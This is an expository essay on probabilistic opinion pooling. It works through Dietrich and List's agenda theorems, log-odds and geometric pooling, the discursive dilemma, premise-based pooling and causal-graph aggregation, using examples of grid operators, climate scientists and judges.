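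2. Every source now gives xᵢ to the excess and xᵢ to ice-free summers, and is certain of the mechanism. By consensus preservation, the pool is certain of the mechanism too.
3. Given the mechanism, an excess never occurs without ice-free summers. The pooled probability of the excess therefore cannot be higher than that of ice-free summers, so D_excess(x) ≤ D_ice-free(x).
4. By event-wise independence, these functions are the same whatever the sources think about the mechanism. The inequality therefore holds in general.

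On a path-connected agenda, chains of entailments lead from each event to every other. The inequalities therefore hold in both directions, so all the functions are equal.

On the climate agenda the chain leads only one way, so the functions can differ from event to event. For example, a panel could pool the excess and the mechanism by taking the lowest credence of any member, and ice-free summers by taking the highest. Credences on this agenda are coherent if the credence in the excess plus the credence in the mechanism, minus the credence in ice-free summers, is at most 1. The rule never makes this quantity higher than it is for any member. It satisfies event-wise independence and consensus preservation, but it is neither neutral nor linear.

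The conditional condition excludes this rule. Suppose one source gives 0.2 to both the excess and ice-free summers, and another gives 0.8 to both. Each source could be certain that the two events occur together or not at all, but the pool gives 0.2 to the excess and 0.8 to ice-free summers, and events with different probabilities can't be certain to occur together or not at all. Theorem 2 generalizes this example. If two events can both be true and can both be false, every source could give them the same credence and regard them as equivalent, so the pool must treat them alike. On a non-nested agenda, a series of such pairs connects all the contingent events, so the pool must treat them all alike.

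Deriving linearity from neutrality requires a substitute for the three exclusive events in McConway's proof. The climate agenda's minimal inconsistent set provides one. The excess, the mechanism and "not ice-free" cannot all be true, so at least one is false. Each source could also be certain that no two are false, and this certainty consists of conditional certainties about pairs. Exactly one is then false, which gives three exclusive possibilities. Their pooled probabilities must sum to 1, and the rest of the proof is the same as for an algebra.

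### Nested agendas and the squared mean

On a nested agenda, even the strongest consensus condition allows rules other than linear pooling. In Dietrich and List's example, the pooled probability of each event in the chain is the square of its linear pool, and the probability of its negation is one minus that square.

| Rise above | First scientist | Second scientist | Linear pool | Squared mean |
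|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 60 cm | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 100 cm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The squared means are coherent because squaring preserves their order, so a higher threshold never gets a higher probability than a lower one. The rule is not neutral, because it squares the mean for a rise above 60 cm, taking 0.4 to 0.16, but does not square the mean for the negation, which goes from 0.6 to 0.84.

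Few panels would want this rule, because it gives 0.01 to a rise above 100 cm when both scientists give it 0.1. None of the consensus conditions prevents this, because they preserve only agreement on certainties. If a further axiom required the pool to keep every credence on which the sources agree, it would exclude squaring but still allow some other non-linear rules.

Small details of the agenda also determine whether such rules are allowed. If the panel reports only on thresholds of 60 and 100 cm, the squared mean satisfies the axioms. If it also reports on a rise between 60 and 100 cm, the agenda divides the worlds into three cells, and only linear pooling satisfies the axioms.

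### The grid agenda and log-odds

The theorems assume that every source has a credence in every event on the agenda, which is not yet true of the grid operators and the model. Suppose somebody finds a way to ask each of them about the other's event. The operators give 0.3 to O and 0.05 to R, and the model gives 0.6 to each.

The agenda {O, not-O, R, not-R} is not nested, so by theorem 1 a rule that satisfies event-wise independence and consensus compatibility must be neutral. But the agenda has only four contingent events, too few for theorem 4, so the rule need not be linear. One alternative is to average log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). One averages these across the sources and converts the result back into a probability, which for two sources with equal weight gives

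D(p, q) = √(pq) / (√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

This is geometric pooling applied separately to each event and its negation. It gives O a probability of 0.445, as before, and R 0.22, whereas the linear pool gives them 0.45 and 0.325. If one source gives an event probability 0 and another gives it 1, the formula is undefined. We can then set the result to ½, so the probabilities of the event and its negation still sum to 1.

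The rule satisfies even consensus compatibility on this agenda. A source could be certain of "O or R" only if its credences in O and R sum to at least 1, and if this holds for every source, it also holds for the log-odds pool. A source could be certain that O and R occur together or not at all only if it gives them equal credences, and if every source does, so does the pool. Similar reasoning covers the other compounds of O and R.

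The rule no longer works when there is a third logically independent event. Suppose the north, east and west lines of the grid can fail tomorrow in any combination, and the sources report the numbers used earlier for outage, normal running and reserve.

| | North fails | East fails | West fails | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Model | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
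| Linear pool | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

The log-odds pool is coherent, because three independent failures can have any probabilities. But each source's credences sum to 1, so each source could be certain that exactly one line will fail. The pooled credences sum to 0.81, so the pool must give at least 0.19 to outcomes other than exactly one failure. This violates consensus compatibility. Theorem 4 implies that every non-linear rule on this agenda does so for some profile of credences. Dividing the pooled credences by 0.81 would make them sum to 1, but the probability for the north line would then depend on credences about the other two, which violates event-wise independence.

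The pool can still be certain that no two lines will fail if it assigns the remaining 0.19 to no line failing. This certainty can be built from pairs, such as certainty that the east line holds given that the north line fails. "At least one line fails" involves all three events, and no list of pairs on this agenda can express it. So the example does not show a breach of conditional consensus compatibility. Theorem 5 does not apply, because the agenda is simple.

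### Whether the axioms are reasonable

Dietrich and List defend event-wise independence mainly by arguing that a group's view on an issue should depend on its members' views on that issue. They call this idea Condorcetian and think it is more plausible for general agendas than for algebras, which are full of artificial compounds. They also argue that pooling one event at a time requires less information and computation.

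Removing compound events still leaves some relevant connections between the others. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) calls independence contestable and questions ignoring judgments on one variable when settling another to which they seem relevant. On the climate agenda, a member may expect ice-free summers entirely because of her credences in the excess and the mechanism. For such cases, Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, pool the basic events first and let the pooled probabilities constrain the rest.

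That 2026 paper finds a better reason for independence in resistance to manipulation, but adds a second condition that averaging does not satisfy. This condition is that the group's value should not change if a source moves its report to the value the group has already reached. Suppose two sources give an outage probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, which average 0.45. If the first source raises its report to 0.45, the average rises to 0.525. Linear pooling resists manipulation of the agenda, but a source can still shift the result by exaggerating.

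The earlier objection that linear pooling can create correlations is weaker on small agendas. On the grid agenda, neither the sources' credences nor the pool includes a credence in "O and R", so someone can still treat O and R as independent after pooling, with credences of 0.45 and 0.325. Dietrich and List note that whether the objection applies depends on the agenda.

The stronger consensus conditions are harder to defend, because they preserve certainties that the sources may not have. The operators' probabilities of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04 are compatible with certainty that exactly one line will fail. But if the operators think the lines fail independently, they give that event a probability of only about 0.52, and the model, on the same assumption, gives it about 0.60. It then seems excessive to exclude log-odds pooling because it rules out a certainty that neither source has. Dietrich and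 List say that the stronger variants are less compelling than consensus preservation, though defensible in some cases.

The conditional version also rules out relying on different sources for different events. If the pool takes the probability of O from the operators and that of R from the model, the result is coherent and satisfies ordinary consensus preservation. It fails the conditional version because the operators could give 0.3 to both events and the model 0.6 to both. Each source's probabilities would then be compatible with treating O and R as equivalent, but the pool's, 0.3 and 0.6, would not. If neither source actually treats them as equivalent, this is a poor reason to ignore the operators' expertise about outages.

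A pooling rule can satisfy consensus preservation and still give a positive probability to an event that every source's credences rule out. Suppose the agenda is O, R and "O if and only if R", and every source gives these 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. By the axioms of probability, each source must then give "O and R" probability 0. Dietrich and List's non-linear rule for this agenda averages the credences and then moves the average x toward ½ by the formula 4(x − ½)³ + ½. The pooled credences are 0.4375, 0.4375 and 0.5, which imply a probability of 0.1875 for "O and R". Consensus preservation does not prevent this because "O and R" is not on the agenda.

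Dietrich and List define a condition that covers this case, implicit consensus preservation, which says that if every source's credences imply certainty of an event, the pool's must too. They consider it almost as plausible as the original condition, but none of the six theorems uses it. When the credences allow certainty of an event without implying it, one can often ask the sources whether they are certain. If they all say that exactly one line will fail, one can remove all other worlds. The three failures then form a partition, and by theorem 6, consensus preservation alone requires linear pooling.

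### Yes-or-no judgments

The same axioms have much worse consequences if the sources and the pool can only accept or reject each event. *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (Ivanovska and Slavkovik, 2019) repeats a standard example in which three ministers judge whether current emissions lead to warming, whether emissions should be cut if they lead to warming, and whether emissions should be cut.

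| | Emissions lead to warming | If so, cut them | Cut them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Minister 2 | yes | no | no |
| Minister 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |
| Linear pool | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Each minister is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. If we treat yes as 1 and no as 0, the linear pool is coherent. The problem arises when we have to round the pooled probabilities back to yes or no. Accepting everything with a probability of at least 0.6 reproduces the majority's inconsistency, while a threshold of 0.7 leaves the group with no opinion on anything.

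Dietrich and List combine their theorems with earlier results on binary judgments to explain the contrast between probabilistic and binary pooling. On the same classes of agendas as in theorems 4, 5 and 6, the axioms require linearity whether the judgments are probabilities or only 0s and 1s. But a weighted average of 0s and 1s is guaranteed to be 0 or 1 only if one source has all the weight, so linear pooling in the binary case means dictatorship. Arrow's theorem on combining preference rankings has the same structure. If three voters rank x, y and z in the orders xyz, yzx and zxy, majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. A linear pool with equal weights gives each of these comparisons probability 2/3, which is coherent. Dietrich and List regard this as a way around Arrow's theorem, but only in special contexts, because if the numbers are degrees of belief, there must be some correct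 ranking for them to be about.

Letting the sources report probabilities doesn't remove the restrictions on pooling if the group must still answer yes or no. Wang and Kim (2023), in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, require that the pooling rule satisfy independence, that it preserve unanimous certainty that an event is true or false, and that the group accept everything its beliefs entail. With at least three sources, only oligarchies meet these requirements, in which the group accepts an event exactly when every member of some fixed subgroup gives it probability 1. This result holds if and only if the agenda is path-connected and pair-negatable (some minimal inconsistent set becomes consistent when two of its members are negated). *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) extends four of its theorems to the same class of agendas.

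If all sources must also count equally, Wang and Kim show that the subgroup must include everyone. The result then holds on a somewhat wider class of agendas, in which a chain of conditional entailments leads from each event to its own negation. A group that follows this rule would believe in an outage only if every source were certain of one. For a similar agenda with two premises and their conjunction, *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) reports that oligarchies are also the only independent and consistent rules when the sources themselves vote yes or no. A group that has to act on a threshold, as the grid operators do, is therefore better off keeping the pooled probabilities and applying the threshold only to the event its decision depends on.

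### Learning on a general agenda

The theorems concern a single moment, but sources and pools also have to update. If the sources already agreed on the probability of what they learned, linear pooling before updating gives the same result as linear pooling afterwards. *Consensus in Motion* generalizes this special case. It restates Dietrich and List's theorem 4 for logical formulas, and then supposes that all the sources agree on the probabilities of a set of propositions, called the common ground. If they learn only propositions from this set, the order of linear pooling and updating does not affect the result.

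In the paper's example, three people all give 0.7 to the claim that an ageing population strains health care and pensions. They give 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 to the conjunction of this claim and the claim that new immigration policies are necessary. When they learn that the first claim is true, their credences in the second become 0.857, 0.714 and 0.429, which average 0.667. Pooling before they learn this gives 0.467 for the conjunction, and dividing by 0.7 also gives 0.667. The common ground remains common after each update, so the group can keep learning this way.

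The paper describes such learning as fair because the new information benefits all members equally. But this restriction is demanding, because people often disagree about the claims that new evidence concerns. On the grid, for example, the operators give R a probability of 0.05 and the model gives it 0.6.

The result also assumes an agenda closed under "and". Since every agenda is closed under "not", this makes it a Boolean algebra, so the general result does not extend to the agendas that Dietrich and List had in mind. To update on R, a source needs a credence in "O and R", which the grid agenda omits. The operators' credences of 0.3 and 0.05 allow any probability from 0 to 1 for an outage given R, and the model's 0.6 and 0.6 allow anything from 1/3 to 1. One cannot ask whether pooling and updating commute until somebody supplies those conditional probabilities. This requires credences only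 in the event learned and in its conjunctions with the events of interest, not in the whole algebra.

### Events that have no conjunction

A set of events can also fail to be a Boolean algebra because some pairs of events have no joint event at all. The grid agenda leaves out "O and R", but that event still exists as a set of worlds, and coherence requires it to have some probability. In quantum theory, a measurement can settle whether an electron's spin is up along a vertical axis or whether it is up along a horizontal one, but no measurement settles both, and the theory gives no probability to the two together. Partial Boolean algebras represent this by defining "and" and "or" only for events that a single measurement could settle together.

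Since no algebra of worlds contains all these events, the sources report quantum states instead of ordinary probability functions. A quantum state is a matrix that determines the probability of every result of every measurement. *A Bayesian approach to compatibility, improvement, and pooling of quantum states* (2011) notes that linear pooling carries over as a weighted average of the states. If one source is certain that the spin is up along the vertical axis and another that it is up along a horizontal one, each gives the other's event probability ½. The equal-weight pool gives each event probability ¾, the average of 1 and ½.

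The same paper finds no obvious counterpart to multiplicative pooling. The product of two such matrices can depend on their order and may not be a quantum state. *Pooling quantum states obtained by indirect measurements* argues that anyone pooling two states should expect to also need the state that both sources assigned before their measurements. This resembles the correction for shared starting probabilities in classical multiplicative pooling.

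The condition for two sources to be compatible also changes. With ordinary probabilities, two sources are compatible in this literature's sense if at least one world has positive probability for both. According to *Effective state as compatibility between agents* (2019), two quantum states are compatible if and only if their supports intersect, where a state's support is the smallest subspace to which it gives probability 1. The two certain sources in the spin example fail this test, although neither gives probability 0 to the event the other is certain of. Linear pooling still produces an answer for them. *Agreement and Compatibility in Wigner's Friend Paradox* (2026) argues that fixed rules such as linear pooling are often insufficient because they ignore how the sources depend on one another, and it derives the pooled state by Bayesian conditioning instead.

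In all these results, each source reports a complete quantum state and so covers every measurement. The results do not classify agendas in the way Dietrich and List do, and they do not settle which rules event-wise independence would allow if each source reported on only some of the measurements.

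## Premise-based and conclusion-based pooling

The ministers accepted both premises by majority but rejected the conclusion, a problem first noticed in courts. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The first judge finds both a valid contract and a breach, the second finds only a valid contract, and the third finds only a breach. As with the ministers, a majority accepts each premise, but only one judge accepts the conclusion.

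Under the conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote on liability itself, and the defendant wins by two votes to one. Under the premise-based procedure, they vote on the contract and the breach and derive the verdict from the results, and the defendant loses. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager called this the doctrinal paradox and wrote, "We have no clear understanding of how a court should proceed" (quoted in Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012). The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that any group that has to give reasons for its decisions faces the same choice, and the problem became known as the discursive dilemma. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting rule that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can guarantee consistent answers to such questions.

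Averaging probabilities removes the inconsistency, but not the choice between the two procedures.

### The dilemma with probabilities

Suppose the grid will have an outage tomorrow if and only if the main line fails (A) and the backup line fails (B). The operators distrust the main line and give A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1. The model gives A 0.1 and B 0.9. Each source treats the two failures as independent, so each gives an outage a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

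| | A and B | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Model | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Linear pool of the cells | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| A and B pooled, then multiplied | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With equal weights, pooling the conclusion gives an outage a probability of 0.09, which both sources assign it. Pooling the premises gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and multiplying these gives an outage a probability of 0.25. If the operators take precautions when the probability is above 0.2, they will take them only if the premises are pooled.

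Both pools are coherent, and both give A and B probability 0.5 each. They differ in how they relate the two failures. In the linear pool of the cells, B has probability 0.18 if the main line fails and 0.82 if it holds, whereas each source gives B the same probability in both cases. Geometric pooling can produce either answer, depending on which cells are pooled. With four cells, the geometric means are all 0.09, so rescaling gives 0.25 for each. With only two cells, outage and no outage, the geometric pool keeps the 0.09 that both sources give.

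Which number is better depends on why the sources disagree. Suppose one of them is right about the grid, but we don't know which. Then the probability of an outage is 0.09 either way. The correlation in the linear pool also makes sense, because a failure of the main line would be evidence for the operators' account, in which the backup line is sound. If we instead think that both sources have exaggerated, and that each line has about an even chance of failing independently of the other, 0.25 is the better answer.

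### Independence on premises

In the second part of their work on pooling, Dietrich and List return to sources that have probabilities for every event in a sigma-algebra, but now require event-wise independence only for certain events, called premises. Under this axiom, independence on premises, the pooled probability of each premise depends only on the sources' probabilities for that premise. The pooled probability of any other event may depend on anything, as long as all the pooled probabilities are coherent together.

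They give three reasons for the axiom. The first is that a person's belief about a premise may influence her other beliefs without being influenced by them. In that case, once we know what she thinks about the main line, we learn nothing more about it from her opinion about an outage. The second is Pettit's ideal of a group that reasons from premises to conclusions as a rational individual would, which he called the "collectivization of reason". The third is that one can define a premise as an event whose pooled probability ought to depend only on the sources' probabilities for it, which makes the axiom true by definition.

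The definition makes the axiom safe but doesn't help in choosing the premises, as Dietrich and List acknowledge. The argument from influence helps somewhat, but it depends on how each source reasons. An engineer who infers the state of the main line from past outages reasons in the opposite direction, so her opinion about outages is relevant to her opinion about the line.

The axiom restricts pooling on the premises in much the same way as event-wise independence restricts it on a general agenda. The three consensus conditions now take a simpler form:

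| Certainties that the pool must preserve if all sources share them | Premises on which pooling must be linear |
|---|---|
| certainty of any event in the sigma-algebra | non-nested, more than four contingent events |
| certainty of one premise given another | non-simple |
| certainty of a premise | path-connected and partitional |

The sources now have probabilities for compound events too, so these conditions concern certainties that the sources actually have, not those their credences merely allow. The conclusion is the same, even though this change may seem to answer the objection that log-odds pooling should not fail for violating a certainty that nobody holds. Two other sources could give three lines the same probabilities of failure as before and be certain that exactly one will fail. Independence on premises requires the rule to pool each line in the same way for them as for sources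 without that certainty. So anyone who wants log-odds pooling has to reject independence on premises or the preservation of certainties about compounds.

The set {A, B} with its negations has only four contingent events, so the strongest condition makes the rule neutral but not necessarily linear. The 0.25 does not depend on averaging, however. Each source's credence in B equals the other's credence in A, so a neutral rule that treats the two sources alike must give A and B the same probability. Each source's credence in B also equals its own credence in "not A", so under a neutral rule the pooled probabilities of A and B sum to 1, and each is 0.5.

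A pool that is linear on the premises need not be linear on other events. The pooled probability of an outage is 0.25, which is higher than either source's and so impossible under linear pooling.

### What the premises leave open

If the pooled probabilities of A and B are both 0.5, the probability of an outage can be anywhere from 0 (if the two failures never occur together) to 0.5 (if they always do). Getting 0.25 requires the further assumption that the failures are independent.

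Dietrich and List allow this extra information to come from outside the group or from the sources' own probability functions. For the probability of "rain and heat", they suggest pooling the probabilities of rain and of heat and combining them with an estimate of the correlation, which might come from pooling the sources' correlations. Both sources in the grid example treat A and B as uncorrelated, so this method also gives 0.25.

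For quantities, one can fill the gap by assuming the shape of a distribution. Dietrich and List describe a case where the premises are two thresholds on the real line, and the pool is the unique normal distribution with the pooled probabilities at those thresholds. In the previous section's sea-level example, the linear pool gave 0.40 to a rise above 60 cm and 0.10 to a rise above 100 cm. The normal distribution with these values has a mean of about 50 cm and a standard deviation of about 39 cm. It gives 0.78 to a rise above 20 cm, close to the 0.80 average of the scientists' own answers. But the assumed shape also gives about 0.10 to a fall in sea level, which neither scientist mentioned. If all the thresholds are premises, the pooled probabilities determine the whole distribution without an assumed shape.

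### Agreement on a conclusion

Both sources give an outage a probability of 0.09, but their reasons contradict each other. The operators expect no outage because they think the backup line will hold, whereas the model gives an outage a low probability because it assigns the main line a high probability of holding. This contradiction is the best defence of a pooled probability of 0.25, even though it can seem perverse to depart from a number on which both sources agree.

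Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls such agreement spurious unanimity. In his example, everybody in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to bring in goods and people that will end the old way of life. The rest want it because they expect only a little extra trade, which they think will leave the old way of life intact. Mongin argues that an international organization should not count this unanimous preference as a reason to pay for the bridge. A person's preference alone does not give an outside observer a reason, and here the reasons behind the preferences conflict. Dietrich and List refer to the same idea when they require the pool to preserve agreement on premises but not on compound events.

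Mongin's conclusion doesn't amount to a case for premise-based pooling. He says that spurious unanimity commits the observer to neither the shared view nor its opposite. For the grid, this means the shared 0.09 has no special authority, but 0.25 isn't necessarily right.

Another of his examples concerns probabilities directly. Two people each draw a ball, with replacement, from an urn they know contains few white balls. Neither sees the other's ball. An observer, who sees neither ball, asks each person whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Suppose that one ball in ten is white and both people draw white. Each then assigns "even" a probability of only 0.1, because the other ball would have to be white too. But the observer can infer from each low answer that the person drew a white ball, so the total is two and "even" is certain.

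The linear pool for "even" is 0.1. Premise-based pooling gets closer to the right answer, 1, but is still far off. It takes "the first ball is white" and "the second ball is white" as premises and gives each a probability of (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. Treating them as independent then gives 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 for "even". The geometric pool over the four possible results gives 1, because each person assigns probability 0 to the results in which his own ball is not white, and this leaves only the result in which both balls are white.

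Mongin points out that the example depends on private information. If the two people heard each other's answers, each would infer that the other had drawn white, and both would change their minds. The observer could then accept their new shared opinion.

The operators and the model could be in the same position as the people with the urn. Suppose that each line normally fails with probability 0.1, that the operators have inspected only the main line, and that the model has data only about the backup. Each source then has strong evidence that one line will fail and uses the normal rate for the other. Multiplicative pooling, which suits separate evidence, gives an outage probability of 0.09 × 0.09 / 0.01 = 0.81, where 0.01 is the probability of a double failure at the normal rates. The other three cells come to 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, so the four sum to 1 without rescaling. The reports are the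 same as before, but 0.09 and 0.25 are now both much too low.

### The loss of probabilistic independence

The case for pooling premises also rests on an objection to linear pooling that came up earlier, which is that it can make events correlated when every source treats them as independent. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, show exactly when this happens. In their example, two experts advise an aid agency about famine. Both think that drought and political instability are independent, but they disagree about how probable each is. With equal weights, the average of the experts' probabilities for both events together equals the product of the averages only if

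(P₁(D) − P₂(D)) × (P₁(I) − P₂(I)) = 0,

where D is drought and I is instability. So the experts must agree about at least one of the two.

By the same algebra, the pooled probability of the conjunction minus the product of the pooled probabilities is a quarter of the left-hand side. For the two power lines, this error is ¼ × 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.16, which equals 0.09 − 0.25.

Changing the pooling rule does not solve the problem in general. Pennock and Wellman report a 1987 theorem by Genest and Wagner about rules that make the ratio of two worlds' pooled probabilities depend only on the sources' probabilities for those worlds. With five or more worlds, the only such rules that preserve every shared judgment of independence are dictatorships. Genest and Wagner took this as evidence that pooling rules should not be required to preserve independence. The requirement would also protect independence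 that holds only by accident.

Pennock and Wellman therefore require the rule to preserve independence only between the basic events that a modeller starts with. This weaker requirement allows one odd new rule, which ignores the sources and gives every world the same probability. If the rule must also return the sources' common opinion when they agree completely, the impossibility result holds again.

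Geometric pooling comes closest to what they want. It preserves any shared judgment that an event is independent of all the remaining events given the outcomes of certain others. It always preserves independence if there are only two events, as with the two lines, but it may not when two independent causes have a common effect. Suppose that a hospital can lose power only if both lines fail, and that the operators put the probability of a power loss in that case at 0.9 while the model puts it at 0.1. This disagreement makes the line failures correlated in the geometric pool over all three events, which gives a double failure a probability of 0.167, although the product of the pooled probabilities of A and B is 0.198.

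Bradley and colleagues draw a different conclusion from Genest and Wagner's theorem. They accept that a pool need not preserve accidental independence, but think it should preserve independence that all the sources assert because they agree about causes. The two kinds can't be told apart from probabilities alone, so they propose pooling causal judgments as well.

### Pooling through causal graphs

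A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and no loops. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given its parents, the variables that point to it. The probability of a complete outcome is the product of the entries that match it, one from each table.

Bradley and colleagues pool in two stages. The group first agrees on a graph, then pools each entry of the graph's probability tables separately, for instance by averaging, and multiplies the results. In the grid example, this gives 0.25 if the graph has arrows from A and from B to the outage but none between A and B, because A and B are then independent in the pool.

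Premise-based pooling can give sources different weights for different events, which linear pooling cannot do on a whole algebra. The aid agency could give a climatologist most weight on rainfall and a political scientist most weight on conflict. The choice of weights can greatly change the result. If we use only the operators' probability for the main line and only the model's for the backup, the pooled probability of an outage is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If we swap the sources, it is 0.01. Pooling the conclusion gives 0.09 in both cases, because both sources assign an outage that probability.

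The sources also have fewer and easier questions to answer. With four yes-or-no variables (rainfall, crop yields, conflict and famine), specifying a full probability function takes 15 numbers. The graph that Bradley and colleagues use reduces this to 9, each concerning a single variable.

Agreeing on the graph can be difficult, however, because majority voting on arrows can produce a loop. Suppose one expert thinks poor yields cause famine and famine causes conflict. A second thinks famine causes conflict and conflict causes poor yields. A third thinks conflict causes poor yields and poor yields cause famine. Each of these arrows gets two of the three votes, and together they form a loop. Bradley and colleagues prove that, with three or more variables, a rule must be a dictatorship if it avoids loops for all possible inputs, decides each arrow only by the votes on it, and does not favour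 either answer.

Loops cannot arise if the experts agree on the order in which things happen and accept only arrows from earlier to later. A high enough threshold for including an arrow also prevents loops, but with four variables, more than three quarters of the experts must support each arrow. Such a threshold may leave out most arrows, and each missing arrow imposes an independence on the pool that perhaps no expert believes in.

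After the vote, it isn't obvious what to ask the experts who were outvoted. An expert may think that conflict lowers yields and not the reverse, while the group's graph has an arrow from yields to conflict. When asked how probable conflict is given poor yields, she could treat poor yields as a sign of conflict and give a high probability. She could also imagine that an outside cause had ruined the crops and leave her probability of conflict unchanged. Bradley and colleagues consider asking her to suppose that the group's graph is correct, but they say it is unclear how her answer would follow from her own probabilities.

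The direction of the arrows can change the pooled probabilities even when it doesn't change any source's probability function. Pennock and Wellman show this with two sources that assign probabilities to two events, averaging the entries of the sources' tables. When the arrow runs from the first event to the second, the pooled probability of both is 0.3. When they reverse the arrow and recalculate the tables from the same probability functions, it is 0.333. They prove that no rule can combine tables entry by entry, depend only on the sources' probability functions, preserve complete agreement and avoid dictatorship. This result doesn't apply to the two-stage method, because that method also uses the sources' opinions about causes, but this makes the method only as good as the reasons for the direction of each arrow.

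### Which procedure finds the truth more often

In a court or on an expert panel, one can also ask which procedure is more accurate. The main comparisons concern yes-or-no judgments. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, assume that there is a correct answer and use Condorcet's jury theorem, according to which a majority of independent and fairly reliable voters is more reliable than any one of them. Using the same approach, Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, had already reported that the premise-based procedure is clearly better at reaching the truth for the right reasons, without mistakes along the way. If only the final answer matters, the premise-based procedure is still usually better, but in some cases the conclusion-based procedure is more reliable.

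Suppose there are three judges whose errors are independent, and two premises that are each as likely to be true as false. If the judges vote on each premise, the group is right for the right reasons when a majority is right about each one. If they vote on the conclusion, the group is right for the right reasons when a majority of the judges are each right about both premises.

| Each judge's reliability on a premise | Procedure | Correct verdict | Correct for the right reasons |
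|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | premise-based | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | conclusion-based | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | premise-based | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | conclusion-based | 0.89 | 0.70 |

The conclusion-based procedure does well with weak judges because it rarely finds a defendant liable, and in this setting three out of four defendants are not liable. This bias would make the procedure less accurate if most defendants were liable.

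Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, compare how well two other approaches select the right conclusion. A distance-based procedure chooses the consistent set of answers that differs least, in total, from the members' answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces such procedures to methods for merging conflicting bodies of information. In the three-judge case, adopting any one judge's answers produces four disagreements with the other two, so the procedure ties between liable and not liable. A Bayesian analysis treats the votes as evidence and calculates how probable the conclusion is. In a 2008 working paper, Hartmann and colleagues judge the Bayesian analysis theoretically optimal, but find distance-based methods easier to apply because they require fewer assumptions.

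Under the table's assumptions, a premise that wins a two-to-one vote has a probability equal to a single judge's reliability. In the contract case, if each judge has a reliability of 0.6, each premise has a probability of 0.6 and liability has a probability of only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With a reliability of 0.8, the probability of liability is 0.64. The premise-based vote finds the defendant liable at either reliability, because it treats each premise as true before combining them.

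Premise-based pooling of probabilities involves no rounding, so these results don't apply to it directly. They also don't establish whether 0.25 or 0.09 is closer to the truth. To determine that, we would need a record of how often both lines fail when the sources disagree in this way.

### Which events are basic

So far we have assumed that the premises are A, "the main line fails", and B, "the backup line fails". Suppose we keep A but replace B with C, the event that both lines fail or both hold. Because B is true exactly when A and C are both true or both false, {A, C} generates the same 16 events as {A, B}. An outage is now "A and C".

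Each source gives C a probability of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the pooled probability of C is also 0.18. The pooled probability of A is still 0.5. Multiplying the two gives an outage a probability of 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 instead of 0.25, even though the sources, their probabilities, the weights and the method are the same as before.

The multiplication was legitimate for A and B because they are independent under both sources' probabilities, but A and C are not independent under either source's. The operators give C a probability of 0.1 if the main line fails and 0.9 if it holds, and the model gives the reverse. The pool gives C a probability of 0.18 in both cases, which makes A and C independent.

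Taking the correlation from the sources, as Dietrich and List suggest, does not fix this. The correlation coefficient between A and C is about −0.62 for the operators and +0.62 for the model. These average to 0, so the pooled probability of an outage is again 0.09. No correlation can restore the 0.25, because an outage is one of the two ways for C to be true and so cannot be more probable than C, whose pooled probability is 0.18.

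Causal graphs don't remove the dependence on the choice either, unless we know the arrow's direction. If the arrow runs from A to C, we average the sources' probabilities for C given A, which are 0.1 and 0.9, and multiply by the pooled probability of A, 0.5, to get 0.25 for A and C together. If it runs from C to A, both sources give A a probability of 0.5 given C, and multiplying by the pooled probability of C, 0.18, gives 0.09.

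If all three events were premises, A and B would have probability 0.5 each and C would have 0.18, which is coherent and leaves only 0.09 for an outage. But a defender of 0.25 would refuse to make C a premise, arguing that people form an opinion about whether the two lines will match only by thinking about each line.

Dietrich and List acknowledge that no purely formal test identifies the basic events, because many different sets of events generate the same algebra and usually none is mathematically special. They instead offer a syntactic criterion, on which an event is basic if an atomic sentence in a suitable language expresses it. An atomic sentence is one not built from other sentences with words like "not", "and" and "or". "It will rain or it will snow" therefore expresses a non-basic event. "Carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming" expresses a basic one, because whether emissions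 and warming occur does not determine whether one causes the other.

The criterion gives the expected answer for the operators, who have words for the failure of each line and describe C by combining them. But we could introduce a word, say "matched", for lines that both fail or both hold. In a language with "matched" and no word for the failure of the backup line, C is basic, and we have to describe B as "the main line fails if and only if the lines are matched". Dietrich and List accept that the criterion depends on the choice of language, though they think the choice is arguably not ad hoc. This defence is fair when all the sources use the same language, but much weaker when they have different concepts, because it is then unclear whose language is suitable.

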